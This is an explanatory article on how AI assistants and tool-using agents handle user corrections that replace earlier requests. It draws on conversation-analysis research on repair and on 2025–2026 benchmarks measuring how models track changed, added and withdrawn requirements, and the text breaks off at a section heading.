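# How AI assistants and agents should handle corrections that replace an earlier request

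## What a correction changes

A correction is a message in which the user changes something they said earlier or how the assistant interpreted it. The assistant has to work out which part of the request has changed, leave the rest alone, and fix anything it has already done based on the old understanding.

The last of these matters most for tool-using agents, which are language models connected to software they can operate, such as a booking site or a mail account. A user can usually fix a wrong answer by sending one more message, but a wrong action by an agent can leave a table booked on the wrong night.

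Suppose a user asks an agent to "book a table for six at eight on Tuesday and email Priya the details". The agent books the table, sends the email and reports what it has done. The user replies, "No, I meant Thursday."

The user mentions only one value in the message. They leave out the party size, the hour and Priya, and would be annoyed to have to repeat them. The table below compares the right outcome with two wrong ones.

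| | Before the correction | Right outcome | Thursday taken as an extra requirement | Message taken as a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Tuesday | Thursday | Tuesday and Thursday | Thursday |
| Time | Eight | Eight | Eight | Lost |
| Party size | Six | Six | Six | Lost |
| Booking | One table, Tuesday | One table, Thursday | Two tables | Tuesday's table still stands, and the agent asks how many are coming |
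| Priya | Expects Tuesday | Knows it is Thursday | Has two invitations | Still expects Tuesday |

An agent that makes the double booking has kept too much of the earlier request, while one that forgets the party size has discarded too much. A table for two on the right evening is no better for the user than a table for six on the wrong one. A designer who fixes one mistake with a blanket rule, such as ignoring everything before the latest message or never dropping anything the user has asked for, will cause the other.

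Suppose a user asks a banking assistant to send a friend 50 euros, and then says "No, 30". The assistant has to change the amount of that transfer, because if it sets up a second one, the friend gets paid twice. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (Van Dam, 2025) lists erroneous transactions among the dangers of assistants that operate software on a user's behalf.

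### Replacement, addition and withdrawal

A *slot* is a named field of a request, such as day or party size, that holds a value. The *dialogue state* is the system's record of the request so far, often a list of slots and their values, such as day (Tuesday), time (eight), party size (six), and recipient of the details (Priya). The *active request* is everything the user currently wants, after all changes so far. Only the user can settle what the active request is, and much of handling corrections is keeping the dialogue state in agreement with it.

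If a user asks for Tuesday and then says "No, I meant Thursday", the correction is a *replacement*, because a new value takes the place of an old one. Tuesday becomes a *superseded value*, one that is no longer part of the request. "And ask for a table outside" would be an *addition*, which brings in a new requirement and leaves the earlier ones in force. "Actually, don't bother emailing Priya" is a *withdrawal*, which removes a requirement without replacing it. An agent that responds by asking whom to email instead has misread it.

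One message can do several of these things. "Thursday, and outside if they can, and leave Priya out of it" replaces the day, adds a preference and withdraws the email, but leaves the six people and the hour unchanged. Wording helps to tell the cases apart, but it isn't fully reliable.

Users put real work into correcting today's assistants. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 undergraduates over an academic year, and one of the five kinds of use they describe includes recovering from the model's failures. When an answer falls short, users may rephrase, supply context or restart. Restarting takes the most work because the user has to restate everything the assistant had already got right.

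### The record, the conclusions and the world

Changing Tuesday to Thursday in the dialogue state is the easy part. The old day may have left traces in two further places.

A correction can invalidate conclusions that the agent drew from the original request. Suppose a user asks for a dinner booking on Tuesday without naming a restaurant, and the agent chooses one that has a table for six free at eight. If the user then changes the day to Thursday, the restaurant may be full or closed, so the agent has to check again even though the correction doesn't mention the restaurant and the user may be quite happy with it. The agent also has to move any reminder it planned for Monday evening, the night before the original dinner. It inferred that date itself, so a search for the word "Tuesday" would miss the reminder.

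The other is the *world state*, meaning what the agent's actions have changed outside the conversation, such as bookings, files and sent messages. Here the restaurant holds a table under the user's name and Priya has an email. Some actions are much easier to reverse than others. The restaurant may be willing to move the booking, but the email has already been sent, so the best the agent can do is a *compensating action*, which offsets an earlier action that can't be exactly reversed. Here that means sending a second email with the new day; elsewhere it might mean cancelling a booking for a fee.

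An agent can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right. It may reply "Thursday it is" but leave the Tuesday reservation in place. It may move the reservation but forget to tell Priya, who then goes to the restaurant on Tuesday. Somebody who reads only the agent's replies will catch neither mistake, so the world state needs checking separately.

Priya is in the awkward position, because the user's "No" went to the agent and she never saw it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) describes a similar problem with higher stakes. A head of state's AI assistant drafts a vague instruction to a defence ministry, where another assistant parses it as an order and summarises it for the minister. Nobody along the way gets a chance to say "that isn't what I meant", so the misreading reaches the minister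 as settled fact. The scenario is invented and the paper is a conceptual review, so it doesn't show how often such misreadings happen. But the same thing can happen whenever an agent passes on a request before the person who made it can object.

### How people do it: repair in conversation

Sociologists who study recorded talk have studied that chance to object in detail, as part of what they call *repair*, the ways in which speakers deal with problems of speaking, hearing or understanding. The founding paper, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), uses "repair" rather than "correction" because much of the repair found in the recordings corrected no error. A speaker searching for a forgotten name is repairing, though there is no wrong word to replace. Speakers also rework phrases that had nothing audibly wrong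 with them, and leave obvious mistakes uncorrected.

Corrections to an assistant only partly overlap with repair. A user who said Tuesday, meant it, and then decided that Thursday would suit better has changed their mind, but had no trouble speaking or being understood. For the agent, the active request is still the same as if the user had misspoken.

Schegloff and colleagues distinguished who starts a repair from who completes it. The speaker or the listener can do either, which gives four combinations. In one of their transcripts, a boy called Ken mentions a "waiter", a listener asks "Wait-er?", and Ken says "Waitress, sorry". The listener started the repair and Ken completed it, even though the listener plainly knew the right word. This is typical. Speakers fix most of their own troubles, usually before their turn is over. Listeners who notice a problem tend to wait until the speaker has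 finished, often leaving a short gap as well, and then point it out and let the speaker fix it. The paper calls this a *preference* for self-correction, meaning a pattern in how conversation is organised rather than what anyone wants.

In the restaurant example, the user and the agent have three chances to catch the wrong day. The user can correct it in the original message ("Tuesday, sorry, Thursday"). The agent can reply "Tuesday the 8th?" before it books anything. If neither catches it, the user can still correct it after seeing what the agent has done.

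*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports 2,053 cases of people repairing communication problems in 48.5 hours of informal conversation among family and friends, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The recordings covered twelve languages, including Mandarin, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language, from eight language families, and the basic system of repair worked in much the same way in all of them.

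The 1.4-minute figure counts only repairs that the *listener* started, with a "Huh?" or a "Who?" or a guess at what the speaker meant. It excludes corrections by the original speaker, such as "No, I meant Thursday", so Abbaschian is wrong to quote it as the rate of repair in general. It also doesn't carry over to assistants. The same review cites a finding by Corti and Gillespie that people start repair less often when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. If that holds for today's assistants, users will leave unmentioned some misunderstandings that they would raise with a friend. The twelve-language study does show that trouble of this kind is a normal part of talking, so it is a mistake to design a system as if corrections were rare exceptions.

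### Third-position repair

The restaurant example is closest to what Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls *third-position repair*, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding that the other person's reply has just revealed. In first position, the user makes the request. In second position, the agent's response shows that it took the request to mean a table on Tuesday. In third position, the user sees that this is not what they wanted and says so.

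In one of Schegloff's transcripts, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing out shelters, and the officer explains that the question was about the roads. The engineer says "Oh!" and answers the original question again, this time about roads. The new exchange, in Schegloff's words, "in effect, replaces an earlier succession" of actions. The correction supplies a better version of the request and also calls for a new response, so an agent needs to redo the task as well as acknowledge the correction.

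A user can catch a misunderstanding from an agent's reply only if the reply shows how the agent understood the request. *Repair* (Albert and de Ruiter, 2018), a primer on the field, describes how people treat the absence of any sign of misunderstanding as good enough and carry on. If an agent reports "Booked for six on Tuesday at eight", the user can check the details and object to any that are wrong. If it reports only "All done!", a user who wanted a different day may not find out until Tuesday has passed.

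Schegloff also found that the correcting turn can have four components, almost always in the same order. The first is an opening, most often "no". The second is an acceptance of what the other person has just said, found almost only when that person has heard a complaint and apologised or made an excuse. The third is a rejection of the misunderstanding ("I don't mean the shelters"), and the fourth is the repair proper, commonly introduced by "I mean". Any of them can be missing. "No, I meant Thursday" has the opening and the repair proper but no rejection, such as "not Tuesday", so the agent has to infer which value Thursday replaces. That is trivial when the request contains one day, but much harder when it contains an outbound and a return flight.

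In the restaurant example, however, the user did say Tuesday, and the agent understood the word correctly. Schegloff's later paper *Third Turn Repair* distinguishes a speaker who has been misunderstood from one who goes back to fix their own wording after the other person has briefly replied. A misunderstood speaker who says "I don't mean X" is rejecting the listener's reading, which does not appear in what the speaker said, whereas a speaker fixing their own wording is rejecting something from their earlier turn. By that test, the restaurant user is correcting a slip, although the phrasing is that of third-position repair and the agent's report is probably what made the user notice it. It would be a pure misunderstanding if the user knew two Priyas, the agent emailed the wrong one, and the user replied: "No, I meant Priya in accounts."

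After a slip, the user's earlier request contains the value being replaced, whereas after a misunderstanding, the request was already right and only the agent's interpretation needs to change. In the case of the two Priyas, an agent that handled every correction by discarding the user's earlier instruction would lose a valid request to send an email.

*Repairs in a Block World* (2024) applies the three-turn scheme to AI systems that work with images. The model marks the wrong object, the user corrects it, and the model has to mark the right one. According to the paper, a repair almost always makes a narrow, specific revision to something the model has already built up. The restaurant correction is also narrow, because it changes only one of four slots.

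The human account doesn't cover an agent's reply in second position. When the engineer talked about shelters, the mistake was a few words long and the next few words corrected it. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes how, even within a conversation, the user can still object but repair gets harder once a model has misstated what the user said and treated its own version as settled. A tool-using agent's mistake can also have effects outside the conversation, because its reply often reports actions it has already taken. By the time the user can say "No, I meant Thursday", the agent has booked the restaurant and emailed Priya.

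## How often models keep following the old request

Language models usually follow a single, clearly worded correction. They do much worse in longer conversations where the user adds some details, changes others and drops a few, even when they could easily meet the final request if it came in one message. Two studies from 2026 measure this difference by giving models the same task as a conversation and as a single message.

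Both count all wrong final answers, including those in which the model forgot a detail that still applied. The results therefore measure the total effect of a changing request on accuracy, and following the old request accounts for only part of that effect.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the forerunner of both studies. The researchers took tasks from existing tests, split each into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One task asks how long a boy will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long until the boy is ready for the snowball fight, and supplies the figures later.

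When a task was split across several messages, scores fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task, compared with giving the whole task at once. Models kept about 95% of their original score when all the pieces were listed in one message, so the rewording caused little of the drop. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even splitting a task across just two messages made results much less reliable. Models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with guesses and then rely on their own earlier answers.

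After the first message, the user in this experiment only adds to the request and never changes it, so there is no outdated value for a model to keep using. A model can therefore do badly in a conversation full of corrections for reasons unrelated to them. The models that Laban and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now two generations old.

### Changed values and changed tasks

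Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, added changes of mind. Their simulated users change a request in three ways:

- In a *reveal*, the user supplies a detail for the first time, such as being vegan after asking for a restaurant in New York. This is an addition.
- In a *revision*, the user changes a value they gave earlier, so that New York becomes Brooklyn. This is a replacement.
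- In a *task switch*, the user moves on to a related task, such as booking a table after finding the restaurant. Some details carry over to the new task and others no longer matter.

The researchers built each conversation from a test problem with a known answer. They invented wrong values for the user to give first and correct later, and related tasks for the user to ask about beforehand. In the snowball problem, the user might first say that the boy makes 15 an hour, then correct it to 20. By the end of every conversation, the user's request matches the original problem, so a program can check the model's last reply against the known answer.

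The main test put six changes into each conversation, two of each kind, spread over up to seven user messages. GPT 5.5 scored 99.0% on grade-school arithmetic word problems given in a single message, but 80.5% in these conversations. All nine tested models lost between 16% and 23% of their arithmetic score. Reasoning before each reply didn't help GPT 5.1, which scored 83.0% without it and 82.0% with it.

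The researchers also tested the kinds of change separately. The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy in per cent. Each kind of change occurs twice wherever it appears.

| Changes in the conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Document search | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single message) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveals | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
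| Task switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Revisions and switches | 84.5 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 80.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revisions alone did little harm. Accuracy on arithmetic fell from 99% to 97%, a difference of four problems out of 200. On SWE-Bench, a test in which the model fixes real software bugs, it rose from 86% to 90%, but that is only two problems out of 50, too few to conclude that corrections help. However, GPT 5.1 dropped from 72% to 62% on the same bugs after two revisions. Task switches caused most of the decline on arithmetic and database queries. Reveals caused most of it on document search, where they lowered GPT 5.5's score by 19 points, compared with 4 for revisions.

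Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request at the end of each turn in the arithmetic conversations, and had another model grade the answers. GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time with one revision and 96% with two. With one task switch it was right 89% of the time, and with two, 82%. This suggests that when a model gives a wrong final answer after a revision, it has usually identified the new value, at least on problems this simple.

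These corrections were easier to interpret than many real ones, such as "No, I meant Thursday". Most came from templates that open with a phrase like "Wait, I need to correct that" and then repeat the whole corrected condition, so the 97% is probably close to a best case for GPT 5.5.

Some of the worst scores in the study have little to do with corrections. Three of the nine models solved none of the software bugs after six changes, including GPT 5.1, which had solved 72% from a single message. Several agents used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through files. An agent that runs out of tool calls before it tries a fix hasn't followed the old request or the new one.

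### Planted values and withdrawn requirements

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark designed so that superseded information affects the result. A simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements over a long conversation.

The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement in the benchmark only if following it would change the grade. Suppose a user asks for a window table and then drops that requirement. If the only free table happens to be by the window, an agent that missed the withdrawal still makes the right booking, so the test can't detect the mistake. Filtering out such cases makes the benchmark more sensitive, but a wrong answer still doesn't show which old information caused it, or whether any did.

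Conversations come at three levels of difficulty. In a trial run on 627 tasks, easy conversations contained an average of 0.95 replaced values and 0.61 withdrawn requirements, while hard ones contained 2.24 and 2.50. Hard conversations were also longer, averaging 37.1 turns compared with 13.2 for easy ones.

The main comparison covers eight models on 125 tasks, which include code, arithmetic, database queries, summaries and function calling (writing commands for other software to run). The table shows the proportion of tasks each model got fully correct.

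| Model | Single message | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
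| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

Claude Opus 4.7 got 74 of the 125 tasks fully correct when the request came in a single message, but only 23 in hard conversations. The single-message scores look low because 42 of the tasks ask for a summary or a caption, and full marks on those are almost unattainable. Gemini 3.5 Flash got none of those 42 fully correct in either setting. On the other 83 tasks, it fell from 79 correct in a single message to 33 in hard conversations, which better shows how much a changing request can lower a model's score.

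Conversation length alone doesn't explain the loss. Zhang and colleagues ran a control in which the user gives the final request in the first message, then spends just as many turns confirming that nothing has changed. Qwen3.5-122B's average score, including partial credit, was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 when the request changed.

The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. The paper doesn't state the difficulty level of the conversations behind the 0.469, and in the eight-model comparison the same model averaged 0.288 even on easy conversations. The control also removes more than the corrections, because it puts the whole request in the first message, while some requirements in the changing conversations arrive later. Laban and colleagues had already shown that late arrival alone lowers performance.

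Qwen3.5-122B solved 20 of 21 arithmetic problems when each was given in a single message, but only 14 in the control and 14 when the request changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model committing to an answer too early. Because the score fell equally in the control, the drop in this comparison is not evidence that the model followed superseded values.

### The exception in function calling

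Function calling, the part of IntentFlux closest to booking a restaurant, is an exception to the drop in scores in harder conversations. In the trial run with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the score on 105 function-calling tasks rose from 0.657 in easy conversations to 0.705 in hard ones, while the model's score on one set of coding tasks fell from 0.582 to 0.273.

Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse on function calling when the request changed than when it came in one message. Out of 21 tasks, it got 6 fewer right in easy conversations, 9 fewer in medium ones and 7 fewer in hard ones, so adding more changes did not steadily lower its score. Qwen3.5-122B got 20 of 21 right both when the request came in a single message and in the control, but 14 when the request changed. The difficulty level for the Qwen result is not stated.

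When Zhang and colleagues read through the conversations, they found that agents often correctly left out a requirement the user had withdrawn. In function calling, a common mistake with replacements was putting the new value in the wrong slot. For example, an agent asked to move an outbound flight to Thursday might notice the correction but move the return flight instead.

The researchers also tested Qwen3.5-122B on 100 tasks using simulated services such as delivery and travel booking. The average score, which gives partial credit, fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the request changed, with no difficulty level given. The number of fully completed tasks stayed at 19. The loss in partial credit disappeared if the simulated user restated the final request before the end. Real users sometimes restate their requests, but designers can't rely on it.

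### Why the two studies seem to disagree

GPT 5.5 scored two points lower on arithmetic after two revisions. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 31 of its 74 correct tasks in easy IntentFlux conversations, which typically contained one or two superseded items. The models and tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far too wide for the number of corrections to explain.

More importantly, the conversations differ in length and complexity. The one with two revisions has only three user messages, the original request and the revisions. An easy IntentFlux conversation averages 13 turns, during which the user may also add requirements, so the model has to assemble the request while keeping it up to date. When Tack and colleagues mixed revisions with task switches, their results also moved closer to the more pessimistic findings.

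They also tested the effect of length, using GPT 5.1 on arithmetic. Accuracy was 87.0% with one change of each kind over four messages, and 87.5% when they repeated earlier messages to stretch the conversation to seven. With twice as many changes over seven messages, accuracy fell to 82.0%. These results don't contradict the poor arithmetic result in the IntentFlux control, because three extra messages are a much milder test than the dozens of turns in IntentFlux.

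The changing conversation as a whole seems to hurt models more than the number of corrections does. For seven of the eight models in the IntentFlux table, performance fell more between a single message and an easy conversation than between easy and hard conversations, so most of the loss came before many corrections had accumulated. Only Qwen3.6 Plus had the larger drop between easy and hard. The number of corrections may still matter. Every model did worse in hard conversations than in easy ones, and accuracy on arithmetic fell gradually as Tack and colleagues added more changes of any one kind, including revisions.

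The order of changes also matters. Models in the arithmetic test did worse when a reveal or revision came after a task switch than when they had to answer right after the switch. Ordinary requests can follow this harder sequence, as when a user asks an agent to find a restaurant for Tuesday, then to book it, and only then says "No, I meant Thursday."

Restating the current request to the model recovers part of the loss. So does further training, and so does StateForge, a tool that Zhang and colleagues built to track the current request.

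### Old values that linger

*AFVE-Bench* (Chu, 2026) measures the influence of old information more directly. It tests a single replacement in conversations with four user messages. The user asks for a document built around one approach, then for a version built around another. Of 2,799 replies from 11 model configurations, 2,388 (about 85%) fully adopted the new approach. However, 25.5% of all replies still showed the old approach, including 472 of those that had fully adopted the new one.

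Most of those 472 contrasted the new approach with the old. A guide to logging in, for example, might explain how its method differs from an earlier one that its readers never saw. In the restaurant example, an email saying that dinner is on Thursday rather than Tuesday would help Priya, because she had the first message, but the mention of Tuesday would confuse a guest invited later. So even when a model applies a correction, what it writes for other people can still include the old value.

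*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) measured how often a model obeys rules that the user has withdrawn, such as a request for bullet points. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, did so about 11% of the time. It also broke about 21% of the rules still in force, so a designer who checked only for obedience to old rules would miss the more frequent failure. Some of these failures were simple inability, since the model broke 11% of the rules in its first reply, but the figure had risen to 35% by the eighth turn.

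Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to write out which rules were active and which the user had withdrawn. It got the list right on 92% of turns in conversations like those it had trained on, but it obeyed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before. Keeping an accurate list evidently doesn't ensure that a model acts on it. Varshney and Yadav also cite work by Zhu on another 8-billion-parameter model, whose rate of following withdrawn requirements rose from 1% to 40% as requirements of all kinds, not only corrections, accumulated in the conversation.

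Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested the effect of accumulated updates outside a conversation. They gave models a stream of updates, such as successive blood pressure readings in a patient's record, and asked for the latest value of each item. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of overwritten values grew, even when the input length was held constant. The old values evidently interfered with the new ones, rather than just making the text longer.

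In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a similar test on 39 models with 46 items to track. Average accuracy on the latest value was 94% when each item had taken three values and 3% when it had taken 300. More than half of the wrong answers were earlier values of the right item. Claude Opus 4.5 held up best. The far end of that range is a poor guide to ordinary corrections, because people don't change a request 300 times, but an agent that reads a busy stock list or booking log could encounter something like it.

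Newer models have since replaced many of those in the two main studies. By December 2026, OpenAI had moved from GPT 5.5 to GPT-6, Anthropic from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and Google from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash to Gemini 4. Within the GPT 5 series, later models solved more software bugs but scored about the same on arithmetic. After six changes, GPT 5.1, 5.2 and 5.5 solved 0%, 62% and 80% of the bugs and scored 82.0%, 83.0% and 80.5% on arithmetic.

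## Telling a replacement from an addition

Simulated users tend to announce their corrections, but a real user may just write "Thursday". Before acting, the agent has to decide whether the user is replacing a value, adding a requirement, withdrawing one or starting a separate request.

### Variations on one booking

Suppose the agent has booked the Tuesday table but hasn't yet emailed Priya. The table below gives five things the user might say next.

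| Message | Cue | Right reading | Cost of a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, Thursday" | "No", straight after the agent reports a Tuesday booking | Replacement: one table, on Thursday | Taken as an addition, it leaves the user with two tables |
| "Thursday too" | "Too" | Addition: a second dinner, with Tuesday unchanged | Taken as a replacement, it loses the Tuesday table |
| "Thursday would also work" | "Would also work" | Either day will do, so the Tuesday booking can stand | The agent moves the booking for no reason, or makes a second one |
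| "Actually, forget the email" | "Forget", with the email named | Withdrawal of the email only | The agent emails Priya anyway, or cancels the dinner as well |
| "If Thursday is cheaper, take that" | "If" | Replacement only if Thursday turns out to cost less | The agent moves the dinner to a more expensive evening |

"Too" and "also" can add a second request or just another option for the first. If a user who asked for dinner on Tuesday then says "Thursday too", they want to eat out twice. "Thursday would also work" means they still want one dinner but are more flexible about the day. The day slot then holds "Tuesday or Thursday", and the agent only has to remember Thursday in case the restaurant cancels.

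The conditional message is the only one the agent can't settle by reading it. The agent has to look up the prices first, and until then Tuesday stays in the active request. Models seem to have more trouble with conditional instructions. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, a test of spoken conversations with AI models, every model tested followed them less well than unconditional ones (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025). The conditions in that test were standing rules, such as changing the format of replies after a certain phrase, so the result is only a rough guide to a single price check.

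A message can also begin a separate request. "Find me somewhere for lunch on Friday" mentions a new day, but the lunch doesn't conflict with Tuesday's dinner. An agent that overwrote the day slot would move the dinner to Friday.

Whether a new value replaces the old one depends largely on how many values the slot can hold. A dinner happens on one day, so if the user names a second day, it probably replaces the first. A shopping list can hold any number of items. If a user asks for milk, bread and eggs and then says "oat milk", the assistant can't tell from the words alone whether they want it instead of the ordinary milk or as well as it.

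### Where cue words fail

A designer might try to sort messages by their opening words, treating "no" and "actually" as signs of a replacement and "also" as a sign of an addition. But "actually" can open any kind of message:

- "Actually, Thursday" replaces the day.
- "Actually, could we sit outside?" adds a preference.
- "Actually, forget the email" withdraws a requirement.
- "Actually, what time does the museum close?" starts something new.

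"No" is a better guide, but it is also unreliable. If the agent asks "Would you like to change anything?" and the user replies "No, Tuesday is fine", the user is confirming the booking. Van Dam gives the example of a user who asks to transfer 40 euros to Robert, is misheard as saying Robin, and responds "No to Robert". Without a comma, that looks like a refusal to pay Robert. The agent can work out the meaning only by remembering that it just proposed to pay Robin.

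Sometimes there is no cue word. In *SpokenUS*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user that imitates how people talk to booking systems. One example of a correction is "book it for Monday, Tuesday", in which Tuesday replaces Monday. But a hotel guest might say the same words to book both nights. The simulated user also gives long values in pieces, as people do when they read out a phone number. The second piece completes the first, so an agent that always kept only the latest value would record only part of the number.

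A correction may also contain no new value. *Third position repair* (Mostovaia and Pfeiffer, 2023) separates misunderstandings about what a speaker was referring to from misunderstandings about what the speaker was doing. Suppose a user asks whether the restaurant has a table on Tuesday, the agent books one, and the user says "No, I was just asking". The agent has to cancel the booking and answer the question. A user who says "Not Tuesday" has rejected the day but still wants dinner, so the agent needs another day and shouldn't drop the whole plan.

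An agent therefore has to read each message alongside the active request and its own last reply. It also needs tools that can carry out what it has understood. If the only available command creates a booking, an agent that correctly reads "No, Thursday" as a correction may still book a second table and leave the first booking in place. Van Dam recommends giving tool calls a parameter that marks them as either an update or a new item.

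### Research on recognising corrections

Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues (2023) released Repair-QA, the first large set of third-position repairs in question answering, in *No that's not what I meant*. They began with ambiguous questions, such as one asking for the name of the princess in *Frozen*, and paired each with an answer to the wrong interpretation (Elsa). They then asked crowd workers to write a correction that would get the other answer (Anna). The set has 3,305 examples, each with two corrections.

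The researchers checked 100 of the corrections by hand. About 80% were explicit, like "no I mean the name of the younger sister". The others were more like "what about the name of the younger sister?", which could also come from a user who was happy with the first answer and wanted to know something else. The crowd workers knew there had been a misunderstanding and that their job was to fix it, so ordinary users may be explicit less often. 93% of the corrections also contained a fragment, a pronoun or something else that makes sense only with the earlier turns.

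Balaraman and colleagues then tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, by comparing its answer after a correction with its answer to the same question written out in full. The two answers matched in only 11.7% of cases, or 31.9% when the prompt included ten examples of corrections. These figures are now out of date because newer models follow clearly worded corrections well.

Repair-QA also doesn't test the first decision. Every conversation in it ends with a correction, so a model that treated every message as a correction would score no worse for it. However, a smaller model that had learned to interpret follow-up questions but had seen no corrections did very poorly on the set, which suggests that corrections differ from ordinary follow-ups.

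*Mm, Wat?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2025) tests a classifier for a different kind of repair, in which a listener signals trouble with what the other person has just said. The classifier detects these moments in Dutch conversation. Suppose an agent says "You're booked for the 10th" and the user asks "Thursday?" The user is checking the date, so the agent should answer and leave the booking alone. If the user typed "Thursday" without the question mark, it would look just like a replacement.

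The researchers scored the classifier on a scale where 100 means it found every such moment and raised no false alarms. It scored 78.9 using a standard language model's representation of the words. Adding a similar representation of the audio raised the score to 82.1, and adding hand-designed measures of wording, pitch, pauses and repetition raised it to 94.6.

A live agent would probably do worse. The recordings came from 19 pairs of people describing geometric objects to each other, and the researchers selected roughly as many ordinary stretches of talk as requests for repair. Ordinary talk is far more common in everyday conversation, which leaves more room for false alarms. The classifier could also use what people said after the moment it was classifying, which a live agent hasn't heard yet.

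### Corrections in mid-sentence

A user who types the wrong day can delete it before sending the message, but when a user speaks, the agent hears both the mistake and the correction.

In the doctoral thesis *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers*, Heeman studied recordings of people solving transport problems together. Speakers corrected or repeated themselves in 23% of all turns and in 70% of turns with at least 20 words. About a tenth of all words were either words the speaker went on to replace or part of the hesitation that followed them.

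Consider the request "Book a table for Tuesday, uh, sorry, for Thursday at eight". Heeman divides a repair like this into the following parts:

- The *reparandum* is the stretch that the speaker wants to replace, here "for Tuesday".
- The *interruption point* is where the reparandum ends and the speaker breaks off.
- The *editing term* is the filler or cue phrase that may follow, here "uh, sorry".
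- The *alteration* is the replacement, here "for Thursday".

The listener has to notice the repair and then work out how far back it reaches. Repeated words often help. In this request, the second "for" shows where the replacement begins, and the user doesn't need to repeat "book a table". Heeman calls this a *modification repair*. In a *fresh start*, such as "I need to send... how many boxcars can one engine take", the speaker abandons the whole utterance, and there may be no matching words to help the listener.

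In an *abridged repair*, the speaker hesitates but replaces nothing, as in "a table for, um, let's see, six". An agent that took "let's see" as a sign of correction would look for something to delete. Repeated words can also be mistaken for a correction. One speaker in the recordings says "that's all you need" and then "you only need one boxcar", repeating the point for emphasis.

An agent can't always discard the reparandum, the words that a correction replaces. If a user says "Email Priya, no, text her", the reparandum is "Email Priya", but without it the agent doesn't know whom to text. Heeman makes the same point with the invented sentence "Peter was ... well ... he was fired", where "he" refers to Peter.

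The Voice Editing part of Audio MultiChallenge tests how well models handle corrections made mid-sentence and changes to earlier turns. A speaker might say "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six" and later ask for the complete order. A model passes only if its final reply meets every item on a checklist written for that conversation. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 49.6% of the time. The average across 20 model configurations, some of them small open models, was 18.0%.

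The people recording the conversations were trying to make a model fail and stopped once it did, so the scores don't show how often spoken corrections go wrong in ordinary use. Gosai and colleagues also found that stronger models could do about as well on details the user had changed as on unchanged ones. For those models, the main difficulty may be keeping track of everything in the conversation, as it seems to be in text conversations.

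Timing also matters when an agent can act while the user is still talking. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice agents on 100 recorded requests, which they had to carry out with simulated services. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly and how often it used a tool before the user finished speaking.

| Agent | All requests | Requests with a self-correction | Early tool use |
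|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60.0 | 58.8 | 10.8 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 17.9 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 16.9 |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 23.2 |
| Grok | 43.0 | 29.4 | 41.6 |
| Transcription, then GPT-4o | 45.0 | 17.6 | Not given |

GPT-Realtime did almost as well on requests with a self-correction as on requests in general. The last system in the table, which turns speech into text before passing it to GPT-4o, did much worse on them. Lin and colleagues explain that the transcription software may finalize the original words before the correction arrives, so the language model never receives the new value. Only about 20 recordings contained self-corrections, so a single recording shifts a score by five or six points.

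In one of those recordings, the user changes a destination from Rome to Milan. Gemini Live 3.1 started its flight search more than two seconds before the user finished, and searched for Rome. Acting early is an avoidable risk, though it doesn't explain all the failures, since Gemini Live 2.5 did so slightly more often than 3.1 and handled more of the corrections. Searching for flights to the wrong city does little harm, but buying a ticket might do more. An agent can therefore look things up early, but it should wait until the user finishes the sentence before committing them to anything.

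### What the user wants and what is true

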